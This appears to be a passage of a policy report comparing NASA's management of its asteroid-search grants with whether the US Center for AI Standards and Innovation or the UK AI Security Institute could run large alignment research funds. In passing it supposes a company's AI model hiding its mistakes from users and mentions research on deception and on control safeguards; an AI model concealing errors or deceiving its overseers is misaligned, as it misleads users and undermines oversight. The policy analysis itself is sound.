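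NASA's grants could also be too loose for its purposes. Every report of a new asteroid passes through the Minor Planet Center, whose director complained that its host institution had not provided an emergency generator or enough backup power to keep it running during an outage. The center's five-year, $6.3 million grant specified little about what the host had to provide, so the program executive had no way to make the host fix the problem.

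### Five recommendations

The audit ended with five recommendations:

1. Set up a formal program with a strategic plan, a combined schedule and cost estimates.
2. Write procedures and internal controls for managing awards.
3. Work out how many staff the program needs.
4. Plan formal partnerships with other agencies, in the United States and abroad.
5. Require the observatories that NASA funds to coordinate their searches.

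NASA accepted all five. It promised the internal controls and the staffing analysis by 1 March 2015 and everything else by 1 September 2015. The program executive had already told the auditors that he needed at least four to six full-time positions.

Linda Billings, a communications consultant to the program, objected to headlines that presented the audit as a severe criticism. She argued that the program lacked resources and that its structure was not at fault, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com. The program paid Billings, though she did not help manage it, and details in the audit lend her argument some support. The program executive knew about contracts but lacked the staff to arrange them, and the auditors blamed the weak separation of duties partly on a lack of personnel. Still, more money for telescopes would not have fixed the problem, because NASA had increased the budget for awards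 fivefold by 2013 without adding anyone at headquarters to manage them.

### A larger office and two spacecraft

In January 2016 NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO), citing the audit's first recommendation as a reason. The office took over the search program, became responsible for space missions and served as the government's contact point for asteroid warnings. A second audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), gives a mixed account of the decade that followed.

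The office's tasks grew much faster than its permanent staff. Since 2016, it has had an average of seven or eight people, most of them part-time, equivalent to about 4.5 full-time employees. The program executive had wanted four to six for a much smaller job. In December 2024, acting officials held the office's two senior posts. In May 2025, it had only one full-time civil servant, along with a contractor and part-time staff equivalent to about three full-time employees.

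The office's budget per full-time equivalent was about $30 million in fiscal year 2023, when its total budget was $135.5 million, compared with $20.5 million for one person ten years earlier. However, $90 million of the 2023 budget was for a space telescope that JPL was developing. Without the telescope, each full-time equivalent was responsible for about $10 million, half the 2013 figure. The 2025 audit covered strategy and organization and did not examine a sample of individual awards, so it offers no direct evidence on whether the office now chooses and oversees grants better.

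In other respects NASA had improved. By 2025 it had written agreements on planetary defense with four federal bodies, and it had run five exercises with the Federal Emergency Management Agency to practice for an impact. It had also adopted rules for warning other agencies, having had none in 2014. NASA used these rules in January 2025, when the estimated chance that a newly discovered asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%. It notified other agencies and the United Nations, and astronomers kept observing the asteroid and in February all but ruled out a collision.

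The office's greatest success was the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into a small asteroid called Dimorphos in September 2022. The impact measurably shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid, showing for the first time that people could alter an asteroid's course. In November 2026 a European probe was approaching the pair to inspect the result, according to The Planetary Society's *Legacies and impacts* (2026).

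DART is only limited evidence about the office's own management, because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which had long experience with spacecraft, managed the mission. Dreier notes that Congress began paying for DART in fiscal year 2017, before NASA had formally proposed it, and thinks members acted mainly because the laboratory had no other planetary mission to work on next. The small office could oversee an ambitious project because a much larger organization was ready to carry it out.

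The space telescope, NEO Surveyor, took longer to get started. In 2014 NASA was paying to develop an infrared camera that could detect the heat of dark asteroids, but it had no money for a spacecraft to carry the camera. The project lost a competition among planetary missions in 2015, according to a NASA history, *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. The National Research Council had advised against this kind of competition in a 2010 report, which said that asteroid detection, as applied research serving public policy, should neither compete with basic science nor take money from it, according to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects*.

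The NASA Office of Inspector General found the same problem in 2025. The PDCO belonged to a division whose other programs explore planets for science, and it had often lost out to them. A mission that finds a thousand dangerous asteroids may save a city but yield few discoveries that planetary scientists consider important. Such a mission starts at a disadvantage when the same managers and advisers rank it against scientific ones.

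Interrupted funding then made the telescope more expensive. In May 2021 NASA expected the mission to cost between $896 million and $991 million over its lifetime. It planned to launch in the first half of 2026. For fiscal year 2023 the mission needed $174.2 million but received $90 million. Engineers postponed work on the spacecraft to focus on the instrument, and JPL had to renegotiate contracts, which added $136 million to their cost. By November 2022 NASA had set a new budget of $1.6 billion and a launch deadline of June 2028.

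The auditors attribute the increase to unstable funding, though the first estimate was also made before engineers had finished the basic design. Since then the project has gone better. NASA (2026) gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027, which would be several months ahead of the deadline. A contractor delivered the telescope's sunshade ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*.

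NASA knew about the weaknesses in the PDCO before the auditors returned. Its policy office drafted a critical review in July 2023 but never released it, because the office expected resistance from senior managers. In September 2023 the PDCO drew up its own plan to raise the rank of its head, add a deputy and spread routine work among more people. Officials discussed the plan with their superiors in March 2024, but by January 2025 nobody had acted on it. One official said that other posts in the science directorate were due to be upgraded first.

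The 2025 audit made six further recommendations, including that NASA give the PDCO a suitable management structure and write a detailed long-term plan. NASA accepted five in full and one in part. It promised the structure by 31 March 2026 and the plan by 31 March 2027, more than eleven years after it first agreed to produce a strategic plan.

### How many asteroids did the money find?

The two audits give different figures for the share of objects at least 140 meters across that NASA had found by 2014. The auditors reported about 10% in 2014, but in 2025 they put the share at 24% in September 2014 and about 45% in April 2025. Each percentage depends on an estimate of the total number of these objects, which astronomers make by surveying part of the sky.

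A rough calculation suggests that the later figure is more accurate. There are about 25,000 such asteroids, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, so 45% is about 11,250. Telescopes found nearly 500 of them in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. If they averaged 450 a year, they found about 4,800 between the two audits, so NASA must have known of about 6,500 in 2014, or 26% of the total. If the share in 2014 had been 10%, reaching 45% would have required more than 800 discoveries a year. The 10% probably came from an outdated count or a larger estimate of the population. Even the newer percentages are approximate. Dreier gives 40% for January 2019, but six more years of discoveries at about 450 a year would have raised the share above 45%.

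Counting asteroids of all sizes, discoveries increased sharply. Astronomers knew of fewer than 500 NEOs in 1998 and about 11,200 in July 2014, an average gain of about 670 a year. Between the two audits they found over 26,000 more, or about 2,450 a year. But by the estimate above, about four-fifths of these were smaller than 140 meters and so didn't count toward the 2005 law's goal. Finding them was still useful, because small asteroids can do damage, as the one over Chelyabinsk did.

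The fall from nearly 500 discoveries of large asteroids a year to about 400 could have happened even if the program was well run, because fewer asteroids were left to find. The undiscovered share fell from 76% to 55% over the period. If telescopes had kept finding the same fraction of what was left, their yearly total would have dropped from 500 to about 360, so 400 is slightly better than one might expect. The remaining asteroids also tend to be darker and more distant, which makes the telescopes' performance more respectable.

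At 400 asteroids a year, though, telescopes would need about 28 more years to reach 90%. NASA expects the NEO Surveyor telescope to complete the survey within 10 to 12 years of starting it. If the telescope launches in late 2027, NASA would reach the goal in about 2040, roughly twenty years late.

Some of the delay came about because NASA had not paid for newer equipment or for training successors to its survey staff. The facilities it used for asteroid surveys were more than 21 years old on average in 2025. The Pan-STARRS survey needed to replace two cameras and could no longer get some spare parts. More than ten years of larger budgets had kept experienced teams at work, but had not ensured that others could take over from them. Managers of the Catalina survey expected many of their small staff to retire soon, and told the auditors that their grants were not designed to pay for training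 successors on the job.

Arecibo's giant radar telescope collapsed in December 2020 for lack of maintenance, inspection and repair, and NASA lost one of its two main tools for measuring the shape and path of nearby asteroids. The 2014 auditors had argued that contracts would let NASA monitor Arecibo's operations better. With a contract, NASA might have learned of the neglect sooner, but it could not have saved the telescope that way because NSF was responsible for the facility.

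### Did weak management do much harm?

The two audits are good evidence that the asteroid program's budget grew faster than NASA's ability to manage it. NASA increased the budget tenfold in five years while one person handled the program's awards, and he made at least one large award that was hard to defend. NASA didn't create a larger office until 2016. Nine years later, that office still lacked a suitable structure and enough permanent staff, even though its officials had explained what it needed.

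It is harder to show that research suffered. The auditors checked the program against NASA's management rules, but they had no better-staffed program with which to compare its results. The $6.5 million for LINEAR was about 16% of the 2014 budget, but NASA was to spend it over five years, and some of it may have been useful. The three disputed grants, together worth over $21 million, went to facilities that NASA wanted to support anyway. Underfunding did more visible damage. The program had a legal duty and working telescopes for about five years before it got a larger budget, and interruptions later helped raise the cost of NEO Surveyor by about $600 million.

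The successes also do not prove that thin management is safe. Discoveries rose after the budget did, but cameras and software also improved during these years, and some observatories found asteroids without NASA funding. NASA's program executive also had advantages that few officials with a sudden budget would have. He could give money to telescopes that were already running, and other parts of NASA could manage spacecraft for him. He could also judge a survey by counting the asteroids it found, whereas an alignment program manager would have no comparable count.

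## Could the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation manage a large research fund?

Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could soon help another agency choose alignment projects, but CAISI would probably need a year or two of hiring before it could run a $100 million fund itself. Its staff understand AI models well, and a new funder would struggle to find such people elsewhere. In late 2026, though, it had about $10 million a year, no permanent director and no sign of a grant program, and the events of that year had made hiring harder. It would also start without experience of making grants, whereas NASA had been making awards to observatories for years when its asteroid budget rose.

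### A mandate for testing and standards

None of the six tasks that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in its June 2025 statement involves making grants. CAISI is supposed to test models and sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, look for backdoors, compare American and foreign systems, help with voluntary standards, coordinate testing with other departments, and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies.

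The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a month later, widened the center's work. IFP interprets the plan as requiring CAISI to hire leading researchers and work with groups that study interpretability (how a model's internal computations produce its answers), control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users) and resistance to deliberate attack. All three are part of alignment research or closely related to it. However, IFP notes that the plan is only a set of recommendations to agencies. Working with a research group also takes far less administration than funding one.

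### NIST's experience with outside awards

NIST evidently has the legal power to make research grants, because it ran a grant competition in 2009 and funded the Carnegie Mellon center in 2024. As a unit of NIST, CAISI could presumably use the same power. But nothing in CAISI's tasks, NIST's plans for expanding it or IFP's account of its work suggests that CAISI has or plans a grant program of its own.

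The Center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sends a lot of money to outside organizations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST received $1,847 million for fiscal year 2026, including $663 million for outside projects that Congress had picked, $175 million for a network of centers that help manufacturers, and $37 million for manufacturing research institutes. These three items make up nearly half of the budget. NIST must therefore have staff who can check a university's costs and draw up an agreement.

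NIST's grants officials get much less practice at choosing research than at processing awards. Members of Congress name the recipients of the projects they request, and Congress requires NIST to pass at least 85% of the money for the manufacturing network directly to its centers. An official can process hundreds of such awards without ever deciding which of two experiments would teach people more. So CAISI could use NIST's grants office for the paperwork, but it would have to choose the research itself.

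### Ten million dollars a year

For fiscal year 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and let it use up to $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brings CAISI's money for 2026 to about $15 million. Agencies usually have to repay at least part of what they get from the fund. The fund's managers set a minimum repayment of 50% for new projects in February 2024 and began to favor full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back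 $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If the 50% rule covers CAISI's loan, the center owes at least $5 million, or half of one year's appropriation.

The loan covered only those two years, so CAISI probably began fiscal year 2027 with a third less money than it had the year before, unless some of the loan was left over.

The White House had asked for a large increase in the center's budget for 2027. Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning, show it rising from $11 million to $28 million. IFP gives the total as $27 million, with an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion. Both describe similar work: testing advanced models, studying Chinese ones and assessing the state of AI progress.

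The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House version would give them slightly less. CAISI would be growing while NIST shrank, and colleagues elsewhere in the institute might be reluctant to lend it staff or give up their own funds.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its commerce, justice and science bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution was funding agencies at roughly their 2026 levels until 11 December. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate committee next year, wanted another short resolution so that the new Democratic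 majority could shape the final bills. In that case CAISI would not know its budget until at least a quarter of the fiscal year had passed.

Commerce officials could also look inside the department for money to start a grant program. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of the institute's main research account, and the department has a separate fund for one-time expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. But according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, the 2026 spending deal barred agencies from shifting funds to create a program without congressional approval.

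### What a larger center would buy

IFP estimated the annual cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" center, at $26 million, would run basic tests, write baseline standards and give officials a clearer view of the main risks. An "equipped" center, at $84 million, could do every task assigned to it in the Action Plan. The White House's request for 2027 would pay for roughly the limited version.

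To reach these totals, IFP spoke to members of leading AI testing organizations and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies, including the British institute. It estimated that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other running costs, a ratio taken from NIST's budget. IFP also added leaders and support staff, a further 10% for overheads, and money for outside awards and computing.

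| Part of the equipped center | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 |
| Leaders, support staff and other overheads | about 19 |
| Contracts and grants (10% of everything above) | about 7 |
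| Computing (8% of the same base) | about 6 |
| Total | 84 |

The first four amounts and the total come from IFP. The others follow from its percentages. If staff and overheads cost B, then 1.18 × B = $84 million, so B is about $71 million. The four main jobs cost $52 million, which would pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each.

Even the equipped center would have only about $7 million a year for contracts and grants together, enough for 14 awards of $500,000. By the same percentages, the limited center would have about $2 million.

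The estimate is useful for showing where the money would go, but its precision is doubtful. IFP applied one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers. The people it consulted at testing organizations may also favor a larger government role in testing. IFP's comparison with Britain is even weaker. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. But a test for hidden triggers in a model costs about the same to develop in either country, regardless of the size of the government's budget.

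### The bill to make CAISI permanent

Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would make the center harder to abolish but would not turn it into a research funder. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to set up the center at NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The section would expire five years after becoming law, so if the president signed it in early 2027, the center's legal basis would lapse partway through fiscal year 2032.

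Most of the duties in the bill concern security, such as protecting models from tampering and theft, testing them under voluntary agreements, and comparing American systems with those of foreign adversaries. The clause closest to alignment covers standards for the "security and reliability" of AI, and it mentions robustness and interpretability. The bill names no grant program, but another clause tells the center to support activities that keep the United States ahead in AI research, and officials might read this as permission to fund research. Their authority to do so would be clearer if Congress stated it explicitly.

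The bill would also bar CAISI from publishing information from an AI company without the company's consent. A funded university team that used CAISI's access to study a company's unreleased model might therefore need the company's approval to report a failure. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, and without the rule some might refuse access. But an alignment fund would lose much of its value if companies could hold back the most worrying results.

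Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a House rule prevents bills from authorizing more for an agency than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed $100 million in the science committee but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew exactly what the center needed. At a House hearing in July 2026, he told the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year".

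His figure was not for a research fund. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would authorize $300 million for CAISI over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under that draft, CAISI would license the organizations that audit large AI companies and receive their audit reports. Because of those duties, CAISI might have no more to spend on outside research than IFP's equipped version, even with $100 million a year.

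The science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026, a week after the bill was introduced. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Who would run the awards?

If CAISI's costs per person are close to IFP's estimate, its $15 million in fiscal year 2026 could pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computing, and $10 million would pay for fewer than 30. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

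Some CAISI staff are unusually well qualified. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. Someone with his background could tell a serious alignment proposal from ordinary machine-learning work relabeled as alignment, and few agencies employ anyone who can. But the Associated Press reported that the center had lost some of its staff by November.

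A small team could manage a $100 million fund. If CAISI made 200 awards of $500,000 and each program manager handled 20, it would need ten managers, who would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. Each year, that would equal 3.5% of the fund but 35% of the center's present appropriation, so Congress would have to let the center spend some of the new money on salaries. CAISI could not simply reassign ten of its experts, because they would be a quarter of a staff of 40 and an incident serious enough to lead to the fund would also increase demand for tests.

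The center would therefore have to recruit, and AI companies pay far more than the ordinary federal scale. IFP points to two ways around the normal pay cap for senior researchers: NIST's special posts for senior scientists, and appointments outside the standard civil service rules. H.R. 9363 would add a third by letting the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside most hiring rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that too. The limit would hamper a testing center of 150 people much more than a grant program, which could manage with ten.

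Kratsios told Obernolte that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government. That could attract researchers who don't want a civil service career. But a program manager who stayed for two years would leave before most three-year grants had ended, and a successor would have to judge projects someone else had chosen. CAISI would need to stagger the appointments and keep good records of why it made each award.

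### Two directors gone and no reports

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, and MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realizing he had worked there. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced him and left after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director while continuing to run NIST.

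An acting director can sign grants but is badly placed to plan a program that will outlast him or to persuade researchers to leave good jobs for it. Burns's removal could do more lasting harm, because many of the people best able to judge alignment proposals have worked for an AI company. Christiano's years at OpenAI did not keep him out of the center, so the objection may be only to people from Anthropic. Even so, former Anthropic employees would have reason to hesitate before applying.

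In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. The center had published one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House in a 26 June letter to let the center publish where possible, arguing that its findings help researchers and help companies avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He noted that the halt followed a 2 June executive order on classified testing of models' cyber abilities. The order assigned that work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with AI developers and researchers.

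Some cyber tests should arguably stay secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. Alignment research depends more on openness. If one team claims that a training method stops models from cheating, others need to repeat the experiment before a developer relies on it. CAISI could still make grants to university teams that were free to publish, but researchers who want to build a reputation by publishing would have less reason to join its staff.

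The center had also taken its present name by October, and H.R. 9363 would give it a fourth name since 2023, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new term "super intelligence" had also spread to its parent institute, NIST, whose general web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September. Researchers would need to know the new names to search for a funding call.

### Closer to the White House

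In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that CAISI's officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees will influence the center's decisions and soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly that officials were making decisions of great public consequence without explaining them openly.

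Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center has lacked influence. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the administration restricted access to it, but that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders include Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management. His office oversees federal hiring, so he could help the center a lot with recruiting, which it struggles to do.

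So far there is more evidence for the critics' view than for the hope of more money. The White House removed a director in April and the administration stopped the center's reports in June, months before the new arrangement became public. CAISI's place inside NIST did not protect it from either decision, and a closer link is unlikely to protect it better. The White House had asked for a funding increase for 2027 before any of this happened, and Congress will decide how much to provide.

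Representative Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, wants the final spending bills to block a proposed White House budget rule. Akin reports that she thinks the rule would give political appointees much more control over federal spending. She might well hesitate to give a large grant fund to a center whose staff answer informally to the president's aides.

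A grant program would also give those aides more to interfere with. Suppose a university team funded by CAISI found that a leading company's model hid its mistakes from users. The company could complain to the White House, and an aide could then tell CAISI not to renew the grant. With an informal reporting line, there might be no record of that conversation. Congress could reduce this risk by having another agency make the awards, with CAISI's experts advising on which proposals to fund.

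## Could the UK AI Security Institute expand its alignment grants?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the grant-making experience that CAISI lacks. Between July 2025 and February 2026, it ran an international competition for alignment research and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, with a fund that reached £27 million. It could probably run another round of that size with much the same methods. It is less clear whether it could manage a far larger one, since it has held only one round and backed away from a second planned for summer 2026.

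### A research institute close to the prime minister

In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that AISI's work includes developing possible ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). That description is broad enough to include alignment research.

Alignment evidently remained part of AISI's work after the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" that February. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, gave examples of the risks it would focus on, all of which involve people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But AISI opened its alignment fund five months after the name change, and in October 2025 another minister listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its research subjects, according to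 Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

Until July 2026, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham's new government then broke up the department and divided its work among other departments (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (UK government, *AI to power change at the heart of government*).

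The move could slow a new round of grants. Applicants to the alignment fund had applied through the old department's online portal. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder and one of AISI's partners, went to a different department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. He considered the whole change unnecessary, so his estimate may be too high.

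AISI now sits beside a new AI Taskforce whose job is to use AI for economic growth and better public services. The Taskforce's officials might not welcome research that gives people reasons to delay using a model. CAISI has a similar problem with the White House, but the British government announced its arrangement, so Parliament at least knows which ministers to question.

### Budget and staff

AISI received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that this was part of a £2 billion AI package for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those years, the £240 million would give AISI £60 million a year. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million.

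At $1.34 to the pound, these figures equal $80 million to $88 million, or eight to nine times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. A loan raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, and AISI has five to six times that amount.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. Security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had put pressure on governments, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Britain has therefore already done roughly what this report imagines a legislature doing. The money is for research, technical standards and testing AI systems, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not mention alignment grants or say how many years the sum covers. After the budget, the trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)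 listed the same £120 million within a package of more than £415 million for AI security. If AISI had three years to spend the £120 million, its annual budget would rise by about 60%.

AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to its *The Alignment Project*. It attributes this to a "unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a startup, but doesn't explain there how the structure affects pay. Besides contributing to AISI's own experiments, these researchers help to choose and supervise the projects it funds.

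### Two smaller programs

AISI's first grant program, Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on the risks of using AI in places such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security, including misuse and ways around a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes both programs. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the Challenge Fund had £5 million. That is enough for 25 grants of the largest size.

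Neither program was mainly about alignment, but AISI used the Challenge Fund to try out a way of choosing projects. Applicants submitted a short proposal, and shortlisted applicants worked with an AISI researcher on a full one. AISI also asked for research that would not happen without the grant. Few funders can check whether that is true, but the condition at least makes applicants address it.

### How AISI chose 60 projects

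AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public research funder. Most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors could buy stakes in companies working on alignment.

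This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had supported about $12 million worth of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The new fund was worth about $20 million. ARIA, however, was already spending £59 million on a related program called Safeguarded AI. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

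The call was for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that would not attempt them. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* set out a fast timetable.

| Stage | Planned dates | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers send in short proposals | 30 July to 10 September 2025 | 6 weeks |
| AISI checks eligibility and draws up a shortlist | 10 to 17 September | 1 week |
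| Shortlisted applicants write full proposals with help from AISI | 17 September to 15 October | 4 weeks |
| Reviewers assess the proposals and a board decides | 15 October to between 5 and 19 November | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Projects start | After AISI and the applicant sign an agreement | About 2 weeks |

The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date. Some winners may have heard earlier, and ministers timed the news for an international AI summit in India, so the gap doesn't measure the delay exactly. AISI went from opening the call to announcing 60 awards in less than seven months. An American agency whose one-year money arrived on 1 March would have about the same time, but it would also have to write the call in those months, whereas AISI had its call and partners ready on the first day.

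The short first stage saved researchers a lot of work. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and funded 60 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The overall success rate was about 7.5%, not much better than the 4% in NIH's Challenge Grants, but most unsuccessful applicants had written only a short proposal.

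AISI's researchers, whom it calls research sponsors, read the short proposals and judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether someone could use the results) and the team's capacity to do the work. A proposal had to pass all five, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants. Reading 800 proposals for 20 minutes each takes about 270 hours, so AISI would have needed seven full-time readers to meet its one-week target. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, which saved more time but left hundreds of researchers to guess why they had been rejected.

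A sponsor then helped each shortlisted team sharpen its question, methods and budget. This step probably took the most staff time. If sponsors spent ten hours on each of the 101 proposals, the work would have occupied six or seven full-time researchers for the four weeks. AISI could find that many among its 100 technical staff, but a fund several times larger would take many of them away from testing models unless AISI hired more sponsors or gave each team less help.

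A panel of expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a board, rather than the sponsors, decided which to fund. AISI kept sponsors off the panel so that they would not argue for projects they had helped to write. In contrast, NASA's program executive was involved in every stage of an asteroid award. AISI's separation has limits, since sponsors help decide who reaches the shortlist and later monitor the winners, but at least two other groups look at a proposal before it is funded.

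### What the money bought

By February 2026, new contributions had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million. If AISI spent all of it on the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The original fund would have paid for about 33 projects of that size, so the added money nearly doubled the number of awards without a new call for proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its contribution went to projects reviewers had already vetted. NSF did much the same with its stimulus money in 2009.

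Extra money can pay for weaker work, but projects had to pass all five criteria, which should have set a minimum standard. AISI's announcement didn't include scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the last projects funded were weaker than the others. The application figures also don't show how many of the remaining 740 or so applications deserved funding, so they are limited evidence about what a much larger fund could support.

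AISI described three of the winners. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. For example, they will study how a system's behavior changes when its designers make it forget.

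In the third project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to make the outcome of training easier to predict, and then to steer it away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which an AI company with no interest in safety would also value. If the steering fails, the fund will have paid only for a better optimizer. It is hard to judge from a summary how likely the steering is to fail.

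AISI chose these three examples itself, and they may not be typical. They do show that it persuaded well-known people in economics and physics to work on alignment, or at least to describe their work that way. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the 60 projects are in eight countries, so researchers in most of the 42 countries with applicants received no grants.

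The award to LawZero also shows how hard it is to avoid conflicts of interest in a small field. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says Bengio is one of the program's expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus. AISI's description of the selection process gives advisers no part in choosing awards, and the institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onward. That is a reasonable safeguard, but a list of who stepped aside from which decisions would be more convincing.

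### Oversight and short projects

AISI usually pays grants monthly, after the work is done, and only if the team reports on agreed milestones. A research sponsor typically talks to each team once a month. If a project fails, AISI and its partners can stop funding it or ask for some of the money back. NASA had much less control over the host of its Minor Planet Center.

Monitoring should take far less of AISI's time than choosing projects did. Sixty monthly calls, at two hours each including preparation, would take 120 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. AISI pays in arrears, which could be awkward for a small nonprofit with no savings, but it can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

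The recommended project length is a bigger weakness. AISI advised applicants to plan projects of 4 to 6 months if it would fund them directly, and of 6 to 24 months in the program as a whole. At a webinar, applicants pointed out that they could hardly recruit anyone in the two weeks between an agreement and the start of work. AISI replied that applicants could include hiring time in their plans and that it would consider later start dates.

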